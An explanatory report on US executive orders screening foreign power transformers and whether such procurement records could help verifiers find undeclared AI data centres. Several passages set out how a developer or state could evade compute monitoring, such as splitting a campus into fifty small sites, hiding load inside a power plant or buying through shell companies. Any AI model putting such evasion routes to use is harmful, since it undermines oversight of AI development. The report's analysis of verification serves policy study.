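# Security reviews of imported power transformers and whether they could help track AI data centres

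## Why transformers matter to both grid security and AI monitoring

A power transformer raises or lowers voltage. Power companies send electricity long distances at high voltage because less of it is lost as heat, and transformers near the customer bring the voltage back down. Since 2020 the United States government has treated foreign-made transformers and other heavy grid equipment as a security risk. Executive Order 13920 of 1 May 2020 (the 2020 order) let the Secretary of Energy block purchases of such equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage transmission network and the generation that keeps it reliable. Executive Order 14421 of 26 August 2026 (the 2026 order) revives and widens that scheme, and the Department of Energy's implementing rules are due about 24 December 2026. Reliability standards for utilities, investigations of the transformer market and state law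 also address parts of this risk.

A large AI data centre also needs power transformers. Companies train and run AI models on clusters, which are large groups of AI chips at one site or several linked sites, and a big cluster draws as much power as a city. Researchers who study how governments could check compliance with AI rules have suggested that data-centre suppliers' records might help to find undeclared clusters. A government that already screens transformer purchases for security may hold some of those records. How useful they are depends on whether they show who will use the transformers and for what.

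### From the transmission line to the chip

Yury Dvorkin, a power engineer at Johns Hopkins University, says in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that electricity passes through several transformers on its way from generator to user. A transmission line, typically at 138 to 500 kilovolts, supplies a large data centre through a substation on or beside the site. Circuit breakers there cut the current if a fault occurs, and the main transformers lower the voltage to a medium level, often 34.5 kilovolts. Cables carry the power around the campus, and much smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage again to a few hundred volts.

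The current next passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with power electronics that keeps the computers running through a dip or a short outage, usually until diesel or gas generators start. It then runs to the racks, where power supplies turn it into direct current and regulators on the circuit boards lower the voltage to about one volt at the chip.

Equipment specific to data centres sits at the lower end of this chain. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) counts a data centre's own transformers and UPS separately from the wider grid's transformers; the data-centre type contains about 280 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere of capacity, compared with 66 for a conventional transformer. Engineering is also changing fastest at this end. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues,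 2026) reviews designs that distribute direct current at higher voltage or replace the iron-cored transformer with power electronics. These designs start at medium voltage and leave the large substation transformers mostly unchanged.

Either the utility or the customer may own that substation, depending on the site. Ownership determines whose name is on the order for the main transformers.

### Built to order, and slow to replace

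Engineers rate a transformer in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt for a load like a data centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) gives the US legal definition of a distribution transformer, the kind on poles and in street cabinets: it takes in 34.5 kilovolts or less, puts out 600 volts or less and, by a Department of Energy rule, has a capacity of at most 5 MVA. Large power transformers, which link a transmission line to a lower voltage, have no equally settled definition. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts them from 100 MVA upwards in figures that appear in Transformers-Magazine's *Transformer Shortage Fuels Grid Investment* (2026), and 100 MVA is a convenient threshold to adopt. One large power transformer can serve many thousands of customers, who all lose power if it fails, so the Congressional Research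 Service calls it a single-point vulnerability.

Manufacturers build most large transformers to order. Input and output voltages, cooling, controls and local engineering rules differ between substations, so one utility's spare often will not fit another's site. A 100 MVA transformer contains on average about 103 tons of steel and 6.6 tons of copper, according to Yao and Dvorkin. Its core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, and *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that only one American mill produces it. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend standard designs, which would let one unit replace another, but the industry has standardised little so far.

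Waiting times for transformers in 2026 are less certain than headlines suggest. The most widely quoted figures are 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for a generator step-up unit, which connects a power station to the grid. They come from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, and trade newsletters were still repeating them more than a year later. PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, pv magazine (2026) reported in May. Tuddenham reports that waits have quadrupled since 2022, from roughly half a year to more than two years. That closely resembles a February 2024 figure for distribution transformers in the Congressional Research Service report. One consultancy found that the wait for those smaller transformers had fallen to 30 weeks by mid-2025, so the fourfold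 rise is a poor guide to waits for large ones.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the engineering drawings, and that utilities wait longer because their approved-vendor lists exclude unfamiliar makers. Power Magazine found the claim difficult to validate. Tarver has a commercial interest in making it, and his estimate leaves out the time needed to prepare and approve the drawings. For a large unit from an established maker, a reasonable estimate is two and a half years, with four years at the upper end.

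These waits matter for monitoring because a data centre takes only 18 to 36 months to build, according to Song and colleagues. A developer who wants power on opening day therefore has to order the transformers around the time construction starts, or earlier. That order is one of the earliest physical commitments to a site, and it may come two years before the chips arrive. Such an early signal would be attractive to a monitor, but the site's eventual user may not have signed anything by then.

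### A 300-megawatt site

Take a campus that draws 300 megawatts (MW) at its grid connection, cooling included. Megawatts measure the power that does useful work. A transformer also has to carry current that sloshes back and forth without doing any, and the power factor, the ratio of useful to total power, accounts for it. At a power factor of 0.95 the site needs

300 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 316 MVA.

Three 100 MVA transformers can't supply the full load, so the site needs four. If one fails, the remaining three can carry 300 MVA, or 285 MW of useful power, and the operator has to shut down 15 MW of load until the failed one is replaced. Because lead times are long, a careful buyer orders a fifth, which brings the order to five large power transformers with a combined rating of 500 MVA.

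Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each including their share of the server. At that rate, 300 MW would power 250,000 H100s. But the H100 dates from 2022, and its successors each draw more power. If each current chip needs 2 to 3 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site holds 100,000 to 150,000. Those fewer chips need not do less computing, because newer chips do more per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that performance per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so a transformer of fixed size can support more computation over time.

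However, nothing in the order identifies the site as a data centre. A large steelworks that melts scrap electrically could place the same order, as could an industrial park of six factories that draw 50 MW each, or a utility replacing four ageing units and buying a spare. The specification sheet lists voltages, capacity, cooling and tests, but little or nothing about how the electricity will be used. A 300 MW solar farm would need similar capacity, but it would order step-up units, which would be recognisable from the design. Power Magazine describes data centres, new factories and renewable-energy projects competing for the same equipment.

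An official who guessed that the buyer was building a data centre would often be right. Tuddenham reports that data centres could account for as much as two-thirds of the equipment shortfall projected in the Johns Hopkins study, although their share of orders may differ. To confirm the guess, the official would need another record tying the five transformers to a particular site and its tenant.

### The buyer of record and the end user

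The buyer of record is the company named on the purchase contract or the customs entry. The end user is the company whose computers the equipment will power. In the simplest case, a technology company that builds its own campus and buys the transformers is both, but often there are several firms between the buyer and the end user.

The buyer named on a transformer order may not be the company that will use the data centre. If the utility owns the substation, it places the order, and the paperwork looks the same as it would for a new suburb. Dvorkin told Trapnell that utilities now have to outbid data-centre developers for transformers, and either could be buying for the same site. A construction contractor may also buy on a developer's behalf, and any of these buyers may go through a broker such as Tarver, who adds 12 to 15 per cent to the factory price. Buyers' names are even less informative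 for distribution transformers. The Congressional Research Service notes that commercial and industrial customers get these through distributors, whereas most utilities buy directly from the maker. Once the data centre is built, its owner may lease it to a cloud company that rents the chips to an AI developer.

Timing makes this worse, because equipment can be ordered long before its end user signs a contract. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines from GE Vernova roughly two years before it signed a twenty-year agreement to supply Microsoft with their electricity. The account comes from an investors' newsletter and concerns turbines, but the same scarcity pushes transformer buyers to order early. If that sequence is right, a complete and honest record of the turbine order would have listed Chevron as the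 buyer and "power generation" as the purpose. Microsoft could have been added later only if someone had a duty to update the record.

A grid connection request contains more information than a transformer order, which on its own gives neither the location nor the size of the load. According to Song and colleagues, the developer notifies the grid operator of its plans, and the two work through them until they agree on a connection. The resulting file records both the load's size and its location. These files are not fully reliable, because developers have filed speculative requests and have applied for one project in several places. Some operators now screen for duplicates.

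### What a grid-security official asks, and what an AI monitor asks

Grid security officials want to know who made a transformer and who controls the maker, because they fear sabotage and supply disruptions. Modern transformers come with electronic monitoring and voltage controls, some of which connect to a network, and a hostile maker could build in a backdoor or a hidden defect. Tuddenham reports that in the Johns Hopkins model, a trade disruption that removes up to 70 per cent of the materials from unstable trading partners widens the projected American transformer shortage from almost 15 per cent to about 25 per cent. These percentages are rough because manufacturers publish little about their output, so the model tracks copper, steel and other inputs instead of finished transformers, but such a disruption would almost certainly widen the shortage.

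This official is less concerned with who the customer is. A compromised transformer is dangerous because of its position in the network, whether it supplies a hospital or a data centre, and a transformer from a trusted factory is not a concern, whoever buys it.

By contrast, an official who monitors AI needs to know who will use the transformer, where it will go, how large the load is and what the power is for. The maker's nationality has no bearing on whether 100,000 chips are about to start work at an unreported site. American-made transformers matter to this official as much as imported ones, so a procedure that covers only imports would miss some of the relevant transformers, even if it recorded every end user correctly.

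### What the AI verification papers propose

The papers that connect power equipment with AI monitoring are mostly about how states could verify an international agreement on AI when one party is trying to cheat. This is a harder problem than domestic reporting because the cheating party has the resources of a government.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early list of ten methods, three of which bear on transformers. Energy monitoring would measure the electricity reaching a suspected site, using grid data obtained by espionage or devices that measure grid activity, and estimate from it how much computing is done there. Customs analysis would look for imports of AI chips or "other critical components" far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. Financial intelligence would have banks flag unusually large purchases of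 specialised AI hardware. Each method could be evaded. A violator could put the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would not stand out, make chips domestically or use older ones, or buy through shell companies. Energy monitoring may also be precise enough to catch only large violations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues hope that combining methods will let one cover the gaps in another.

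Scher and Thiergart respond to the energy proposal in an appendix that argues for tracking chips instead of data centres. Their main point is that distributed training techniques let chips at separate sites work on one model. If these techniques work well enough, a state could spread 100,000 chips over twenty sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, which they compare to the consumption of some 5,500 American homes and judge too little to reveal a secret site. They suppose for illustration that splitting up the chips would raise the cost by 30 per cent, and think a determined government would pay it.

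A developer could also avoid the five-transformer order by splitting the 300 MW campus into fifty sites of 6 MW. Each site would need about 6.3 MVA, which two ordinary distribution transformers of up to 5 MVA each can supply from a local line. The developer would not have to buy any large power transformers, and none of the sites would have to connect to the high-voltage network that the two executive orders cover.

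Scher and Thiergart raise two further objections. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so an inspector who tracked power would mostly visit the wrong buildings. That share has probably fallen since. Their second objection, which has held up better, is that fewer than twenty factories make the advanced chips, so a monitor would have few sites to watch. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Department of Energy counted 34 manufacturers in the American market for distribution transformers alone.

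They do allow that a focus on data centres may be enough where the situation is "not very adversarial", and give domestic regulation as an example. An American developer that signs contracts in its own name and files customs entries under penalty of law is much closer to that case than to a state hiding chips in fifty warehouses. Even in the international setting, they would monitor data-centre construction as well as chips.

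*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, contains the most explicit mention of supplier records, though it is brief. Baker and colleagues write that public statements by data-centre suppliers, and documents the suppliers disclose privately, "could help reveal hidden AI data centers", because such sites contain many specialised components besides the chips. They class this idea as one of fifteen "merely supplemental" methods, which either cover too little to settle any of the questions a verifier must answer, or could clearly be evaded by a cheat even if the verifier did everything well. They rank six approaches above these fifteen, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and whistleblower programmes.

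They still see some value in the weaker methods, because a cheat who works around one may run into another. They give the example of a state that hides a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater. It would probably have to hire one of the few firms that know how to do this, and someone at that firm might talk. They also count suppliers' employees as possible whistleblowers. One could be a transformer maker's sales engineer, who has to ask what load the transformer will carry.

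Baker and colleagues already consider specialised components a weak clue to computing, and large power transformers are among the weaker examples because steelworks and utilities buy them too. A UPS for a computer hall, or liquid cooling for dense racks of chips, has fewer other uses. The transformer's advantages are that it is big, that the buyer must order it early, and that governments have begun to screen it for other reasons.

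### The emergency power behind the two orders

The 2020 and 2026 orders both rest on the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Before using it, a president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. While it lasts, the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and may require people to keep records of those transactions and report on them. The requirement of a foreign interest is the most important limit for AI monitoring. If an American company builds transformers in an American factory for an American data centre, and no foreign party has an interest in the deal, the act gives the president no power over the sale.

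## The 2020 executive order and the ban that lasted months

On 26 September 2017 the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) ordered a large transformer from Jiangsu Huapeng, a Chinese manufacturer, for a substation at Ault, Colorado. WAPA is part of the Department of Energy and runs high-voltage lines across the western states. Jiangsu Huapeng shipped the transformer from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Before the ship docked, WAPA told the company to cancel its plans for delivery and installation. WAPA then took the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories, a Department of Energy research site in New Mexico. This account comes from Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, which drew on public contract documents and interviews with Jim Cai, Jiangsu Huapeng's North American representative.

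The contract documents are the firmest evidence. They show the 2017 order, worth nearly $3 million, and a $6.1 million contract of 25 September 2019 with a Texas firm for another transformer at Ault and equipment for two other sites, with Croatia as the place of performance. *Follow Up Comments of David Jonas Bardin* (2021) cites a 2018 construction notice for WAPA's plan to replace three 167 MVA transformers at Ault with one 600 MVA unit. That unit would have more capacity than the whole five-transformer order for a 300-megawatt campus. But even this record has a gap. Bardin, a former senior official at the department, wrote in 2021 that a large Chinese-made transformer was operating at Ault. This is hard to reconcile with a Croatian replacement unless WAPA had bought two transformers from Jiangsu Huapeng, and Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today*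 does count two.

The reasons given for the diversion come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in late May 2020 that federal officials had seized the transformer. *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (Behr and Vasquez, 2020) quotes sources who disputed the word "seized", because WAPA is part of the Department of Energy and the department's headquarters wanted the equipment tested. Cai also disputed it, and said that WAPA had paid in full. According to the Journal, the suspect part was a monitor that detects deterioration in the transformer's insulating oil. Cai said that American and British companies had made the electronic accessories, on WAPA's instructions, which would make the Chinese factory a less obvious source of any backdoor. The Congressional Research Service's *E.O. 13920 and Bulk-Power System Supply Chain Security* (2020) cites only "a report in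 the press" for the transfer.

As far as is publicly known, neither Sandia nor the department has published a finding. Joe Weiss, a control-systems specialist, claimed in May 2020 that the transformer contained a hardware backdoor. Tim Conway, Robert M. Lee and Jeff Shearer, specialists at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examined the claim (Alrich, 2020). Vice reports that they gave it a credibility score of zero because Weiss offered no evidence and was in no position to know first-hand. Latham Saddler, who was better placed to know because he had directed intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, made a similar claim in a July 2021 interview. He said that the laboratory had found added hardware in the transformer, according to the advocacy site Secure the Grid. No published document supports his claim. WAPA's chief executive, Mark Gabriel, told Vice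 that the transformer's fate was critical electric infrastructure information, a category that the department may withhold from the public.

The public knows who bought this transformer, for which substation and at what price, but not what the government found inside it. The purchase details are public because WAPA buys through federal tenders. A private developer's order for the same transformer would have left no such public record.

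### What the 2020 order prohibited

In *Executive Order 13920*, Trump (2020) declared a national emergency over foreign threats to the bulk-power system and prohibited acquiring, importing, transferring or installing bulk-power system electric equipment. The prohibition applied to any person under United States jurisdiction, so it could have covered data-centre developers as well as utilities. It applied only to transactions that began after 1 May 2020 and involved an interest held by a foreign country or foreign national, including an interest in the supply contract.

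The order blocked a purchase only if the Secretary of Energy made two determinations, in coordination with the White House budget office and in consultation with the defence, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. The first was that the equipment came from a company that a foreign adversary owned, controlled or directed, or that fell under an adversary's jurisdiction. This included equipment that such a company had designed or developed but another firm had built. The second was that the transaction posed an undue risk of sabotage to the bulk-power system, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. Martin (2020), a project-finance lawyer, complained in *Trump bulk-power system order* that this did not draw a very clear line for the market.

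Martin also found the start date confusing. One clause limited the ban to transactions initiated after the order, while another applied it "notwithstanding any contract entered into" earlier. A buyer who had signed in April 2020 for delivery in 2022 could not be sure whether the ban covered the purchase.

The order's equipment list has eighteen entries, all for items used in the bulk-power system's substations, control rooms or power stations. They include substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, turbines, large and backup generators, metering equipment and several kinds of control system. The order did not cover unlisted items that also had uses beyond the bulk-power system, such as the uninterruptible power supplies that data centres buy. It would not have covered a data centre's own diesel generators either, unless the site was also a substation or power station of the bulk-power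 system.

The order covered transmission lines rated at 69 kilovolts or more and excluded local distribution. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, uses a threshold of 100 kilovolts, so the order also covered some lower-voltage lines. It was unclear whether the order covered a data-centre substation on a 138-kilovolt line. The line itself was covered, but the order's definition of the bulk-power system included facilities "necessary for operating" the transmission network, and a substation that serves one customer may not be needed by anyone else. The department's rules could have settled this.

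The order also gave the Secretary powers short of a ban. He could approve a risky transaction on condition that the parties took measures to reduce the risk. He could publish criteria for prequalifying equipment and vendors, and a list of those that met them, although being listed would not protect a vendor from a later prohibition. The order also told him to identify, "as soon as practicable", risky equipment already in the system that came from adversary suppliers, and to recommend ways to isolate, monitor or replace it. A task force was to develop common procurement policies for federal agencies. The Secretary had until 28 September 2020, 150 days after the order, to publish rules implementing it.

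### The request for information and the confidential alert

The Department of Energy began with a request for information, *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (2020), dated 8 July. It listed the governments of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as foreign adversaries. It asked companies whether they checked for foreign ownership, control or influence among their suppliers' suppliers, and whether they could produce a bill of materials for software, firmware and hardware. It also asked how they tested equipment for vulnerabilities and whom they let into a site during installation. Other questions covered costs, including the cost of keeping records and answering inquiries if the department reviewed a transaction.

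The department did not ask who had bought what, or where it was. Its closest request was for a list of components that the order should or should not cover, with reasons, and the answers would have given categories of equipment.

The request also narrowed the transformers it covered to those rated at 20 MVA or more with a low-side voltage of at least 69 kilovolts. That would have excluded all five of the 100 MVA transformers in the 300-megawatt data centre example, because their low side is typically about 34.5 kilovolts. The transformers it covered mostly link one high-voltage line to another inside a utility's network.

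The request had drawn 98 comments when it closed on 24 August, according to Power Magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security*. Many commenters supported the aim but complained about the vagueness. The Solar Energy Industry Association wrote that uncertainty over which equipment was acceptable was hampering investment. A council of regional grid operators warned that the vast majority of bulk-power equipment contained at least some components from Chinese companies or companies with operations in China, so a utility with a failed transformer might find no compliant replacement.

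The makers' comments show how little a supplier can know about its own supply chain. ABB, a Swiss manufacturer, said it already asked suppliers to disclose their ownership but was "not equipped to conduct counter-intelligence activities", and asked the government to share what it knew. Emerson, which makes control systems, wanted an exemption or simpler approval for off-the-shelf components. Wärtsilä, a Finnish supplier, wanted the department to concentrate on equipment that can communicate over a network. The comments were about how components reach the factory and hardly mentioned how finished equipment reaches its end user.

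A second inquiry, this one compulsory, went out the same day. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards under FERC's oversight, sent a non-public alert to the companies on its register, mainly owners and operators of the high-voltage system. NERC's *Joint Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* describes the alert as requiring them to report equipment in use that the 2020 order banned, although the order had not yet banned any equipment. NERC gave FERC a report on the responses, and Utility Dive noted that how much foreign equipment was on the system remained confidential.

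The department missed the 150-day deadline for issuing rules. An official told Power Magazine on 5 October that a proposed rule would appear "later this fall". The department had still not issued one in December, when the Secretary acted without waiting for one.

### A ban for utilities that serve defence sites

On 17 December 2020 Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette signed the Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities. The order (Federal Register, 2021) relies on the Secretary's power to prohibit transactions at any time, with or without rules. It applied only to China, one of the six countries. Brouillette argued that Chinese law compels companies to help the state's intelligence services, and that Chinese military planners envisage cyberattacks on the grid around American bases early in a crisis to stop forces from deploying.

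The order bound only a "Responsible Utility", meaning one that owned or operated defence critical electric infrastructure actively serving a critical defence facility designated by the Secretary. Akin Gump's *US Department of Energy Revokes December 2020 Prohibition Order* explains that, by statute, such a facility is in the 48 contiguous states or the District of Columbia, is critical to national defence, and is vulnerable if an outside supplier's electricity fails. Mayer Brown's *Another One Bites the Dust* (2021) reported that the list of sites was not public and expected the order to affect relatively few companies. The department was to notify each Responsible Utility individually.

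These utilities could not acquire, import, transfer or install the following items if a company under Chinese ownership, control or jurisdiction had made or supplied them:

- power transformers with a low-side voltage of at least 69 kilovolts
- generator step-up transformers with a high-side voltage of at least 69 kilovolts
- circuit breakers, reactors and capacitors operating at 69 kilovolts or more
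- the software and firmware in any of this equipment or used to operate it

The ban also applied only to equipment between the defence site's own connection and the next transmission substation upstream, including that substation. A utility could still buy a Chinese transformer for a substation outside that area.

The ban therefore depended on what a transformer was for, which an AI monitor also needs to know, but the utility judged this for itself. By 17 March 2021, and every three years afterwards, it had to certify under penalty of perjury that it had made no prohibited transaction since the order took effect and had set up an internal process to track its compliance. By 15 February 2021, it had to certify that the defence site was a priority load in the plans for cutting off customers in an emergency and restoring power afterwards. It did not have to submit a list of purchases, so its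 certificate would have been the same whether it had bought twenty transformers from Germany or none.

Civil and criminal penalties backed the certificate. The maximum civil fine was the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, which would be about $6 million for a transformer at the Ault price. A wilful violation carried up to twenty years in prison.

### Four days in force

The ban took effect on 16 January 2021. On 20 January President Biden suspended the 2020 order for 90 days, which also suspended the ban that depended on it. The Department of Energy (2021) told utilities that it no longer expected either certificate, and it stopped work on the rules. It still expected utilities not to install listed equipment that a foreign adversary owned, controlled or influenced, but this was now a request with no penalty for ignoring it.

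Jennifer Granholm, the new Secretary, revoked the prohibition with effect from 20 April 2021, the day the suspension ran out, so it is wrong to describe it in 2026 as an existing prohibition. Her stated reason, in the Department of Energy's *Revocation of Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities* (2021), was to create a stable policy environment before the emergency expired on 1 May. The ban had formally lasted a little over three months and was suspended for all but the first four days.

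The revocation did not cancel the 2020 order, as Mayer Brown pointed out at the time. That order ended when the administration let the emergency lapse without issuing any rules, according to a 2026 article in the National Law Review. Before the lapse, on 20 April 2021, the Department of Energy opened a new request for information on how to protect critical electric infrastructure from foreign supply-chain threats. Comments closed on 7 June, and the department's *Securing Critical Electric Infrastructure* records that officials were reviewing them. The next emergency order on the subject came in August 2026.

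### How buyers and lenders reacted

The 2020 order had more effect on contracts than on equipment. Executives on the industry's main security council told Behr and Vasquez that the government had not consulted them before issuing the order. Some welcomed it anyway because they hoped for better intelligence about suppliers. Duane Highley, who ran the power cooperative Tri-State, said the government had told utilities to "Google it" when they asked what it could tell them.

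Investors moved faster than the department. Within seven weeks, Martin reported, some lenders and tax equity investors (who finance renewable projects in return for tax credits) were making developers promise to pay for replacing any equipment the government later judged a threat. Some construction lenders required special cybersecurity audits. Buyers of power projects began checking before a deal whether a project would use equipment made or designed by Chinese suppliers. The department tried to calm them by stressing that "as of today, no equipment is prohibited".

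Cai told Claims Journal (2020) that at least one American utility had cancelled an award to Jiangsu Huapeng since the order, but he would not name the utility. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) describes the retreat from Chinese equipment as modest and short-term, and strongest for items close to the grid, such as transformers and batteries. The replacement-cost clauses have lasted longer and remain in many financing documents. Martin's accounts of the retreat and the clauses are a practitioner's impressions, and he gives no figures for purchases before and after the order.

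These private checks probably recorded more about individual purchases than the government's did. A lender's file on a power project lists the project, its owner and its site, and from mid-2020 it might also list the transformer maker. But no rule required the lender to share any of this with the department.

### What the department learned about purchases

The department learned from the two public requests how companies manage supplier risk and what they feared compliance would cost. It collected no formal certificates on schedule because it suspended both deadlines before either one arrived. It knew about WAPA's purchases because WAPA is part of the department.

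The NERC alert was the only step in this period that made companies across the industry report equipment. *Comments of the American Public Power Association*, filed by four utility associations (APPA, LPPC, NRECA and UTC), described the responses as probably the most comprehensive source on how far grid operations used products from Huawei and other named Chinese companies. The responses went to NERC, and the report on them went to FERC. They covered equipment in use, so they would not have shown orders for transformers still in the factory. The same filing counts more than 2,000 public power systems in the country, but just over 250 were on the register of companies that had to comply with NERC's standards. A data-centre developer, as a customer of the grid, would not ordinarily have been on that register.

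In June 2021, Bardin wrote to the department that hundreds of large transformers had come from China, and asked whether and when it would need to learn where they were. Location is the most basic fact an inventory could hold, and the 2020 order had told the Secretary more than a year earlier to identify risky equipment already installed.

Private researchers were trying to answer the same question from incomplete records. Mabee's *Database of Chinese Transformers* is a list compiled from shipping documents, a WAPA contract and the maker's website. One entry gives a Utah utility, the substation, the voltage and a top rating of 700 MVA, while another gives little more than the buyer's name and a shipping weight of 78,147 pounds. Control Global reproduces a published list of Jiangsu Huapeng's customers, which includes Florida Power & Light and the New York Power Authority. It also includes Bechtel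 and Fluor, engineering contractors that build plants for other companies, so the list doesn't show who ended up using the transformers they bought.

The department had the authority to ask for much more, because the 2020 order gave the Secretary all the president's IEEPA powers needed to carry it out, including the power to demand records and reports. He could have required importers of large transformers to report the maker, the buyer, the rating and the destination. He could also have licensed transactions that the order would otherwise prohibit, and applications would naturally have included the site. But a developer could have truthfully named the substation without naming the company that would rent the computers. A buyer who chose a South Korean or American transformer with no adversary involved would not have needed a licence.

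## The 2026 executive order and the rules now being written

President Trump declared a new national emergency over foreign grid equipment on 26 August 2026, more than five years after the first had lapsed. The order is number 14421 in the Federal Register text, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), but 14420 in the White House copy and many law firms' early alerts. Much of the wording comes from the 2020 order, but the new one targets more countries, covers equipment already in service, and adds inverters, battery storage and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) to the equipment list.

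Trump gave the growth of data centres and AI as one reason for the emergency. He argued that they have made the country more dependent on reliable electricity, so an attack on the grid or a break in the supply of equipment would do more harm. This argument is about data centres losing power, and the order does not treat the computing itself as a risk.

### What the Secretary must find before a purchase becomes illegal

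The prohibition has the same structure as in 2020. It covers transactions in foreign-produced equipment that involve a foreign interest and began after 26 August 2026. It applies once the Secretary of Energy has made two findings, one about origin and one about risk. The Secretary must now also consult the commerce secretary.

For the finding on origin, the Secretary looks for a link to a Covered Foreign Entity, the order's term for the targeted countries and the companies they control. There is a link if such a company designed, developed, made or supplied the equipment, or if it provided only a critical component, the software or firmware, a maintenance service or a means of remote access. A transformer made in France could meet this half of the test if a Chinese company services its monitoring software.

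The Secretary can still base the risk finding on sabotage, catastrophic effects or any other unacceptable risk to national security. The new order adds unauthorised access, malicious remote action and supply disruption. On a plain reading, the Secretary could now object even to a transformer with no electronics, on the grounds that its maker might one day stop supplying spare parts.

The order prohibits nothing until he makes both findings. He had announced neither when the law firm Stoel Rives published its alert, according to *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* (2026), shortly after the signing. A later finding could apply retroactively to any transaction that began after 26 August, but the order does not define when a transaction begins. Stoel Rives suggests it could be at a letter of intent, a purchase order, a notice to proceed or a payment.

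A lot of money depends on how the executive order's definition of a transaction applies to transformers. The definition covers any acquisition, importation, transfer or installation, so each of these steps might count as a separate transaction. A developer who ordered five transformers in January 2026 and imports them in mid-2028 could then find that the prohibitions cover the importation, even though the purchase was early enough to avoid them. As in 2020, the prohibitions override contracts signed before the executive order.

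### Which countries count

The 2020 order applied to "foreign adversaries", and the Department of Energy named six governments. The 2026 order applies to Covered Foreign Entities. These are countries under an arms embargo or sanctions regime in section 126.1 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (the American arms-export rules), and any person that such a country's government owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over. McGuireWoods' *Executive Order Expands Scrutiny of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026) lists 24 countries that the definition probably covers, including China, Russia, Cyprus, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Few of them apart from China sell much to the power industry, so the longer list changes little for transformer buyers.

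More importantly, the Secretary may also designate any country or person whose conduct he considers detrimental to American national security or foreign policy, after consulting the defence and intelligence chiefs and the national security adviser. The National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) concludes that equipment from allied countries is therefore not automatically safe from restriction, particularly if the department comes to treat dependence on imports as a security problem in itself.

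A maker under Chinese jurisdiction already meets the definition, without further action by the department, because China is on the arms-export list. Patrick Miller, a grid-security consultant, therefore overstates the uncertainty in Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) when he writes that companies are working without a list because the department has not said who qualifies.

Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* raises the case of Chinese manufacturers with operations in countries the order does not target. The text probably covers them. A Chinese parent company is a Covered Foreign Entity because Beijing has jurisdiction over it, and the order extends to any company such an entity owns. By the same logic, a European company's factory in China is also covered. Proving ownership remains hard, since a minority stake or a licensed design may not appear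 in any document the buyer sees.

### Conditions, licences and approved vendors

Section 2(b) lets the Secretary impose conditions on foreign equipment that owners bought or installed before the order. He can require them to identify, isolate, monitor, secure, disconnect, replace or remove it. Before ordering isolation or anything more drastic, he has to consider reliability and safety, whether secure replacements exist, and whether essential services can continue. He may also phase the work in. Large transformers take a long time to obtain, so an order to remove one quickly would often leave customers without power or the substation without spare capacity. Stoel Rives advises owners to treat forced replacement as unlikely but very costly if it happens.

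This section is loosely drafted. The Secretary may impose conditions once he has made the two findings described above, but those findings are about transactions, and a transformer installed in 2012 isn't part of any current transaction. The order also never defines the section's phrase "foreign manufactured or operated". Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) finds no sign in the order of compensation for owners whose equipment is replaced, or of relief for projects that miss federal deadlines as a result.

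A purchase that would otherwise be illegal could be allowed in several ways. The department's rules may create licences for individual transactions. As in 2020, the Secretary may approve a transaction on terms that reduce the risk, such as cutting off a maker's remote access, and may prequalify equipment and vendors. The new order expressly exempts prequalified equipment and vendors from the prohibition, although the Secretary can still block them later. The National Law Review article on the reissued order suggests that prequalification could become an informal domestic-content rule, because vendors from friendly countries would seek a place on the list too.

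Of these routes, a licence application would probably produce the most detailed record of a single purchase, because an official deciding whether to allow a Chinese transformer would want to know where it was going and what would happen if it failed. Buying from a prequalified vendor would produce the least detailed record, because the customer wouldn't need to ask for permission.

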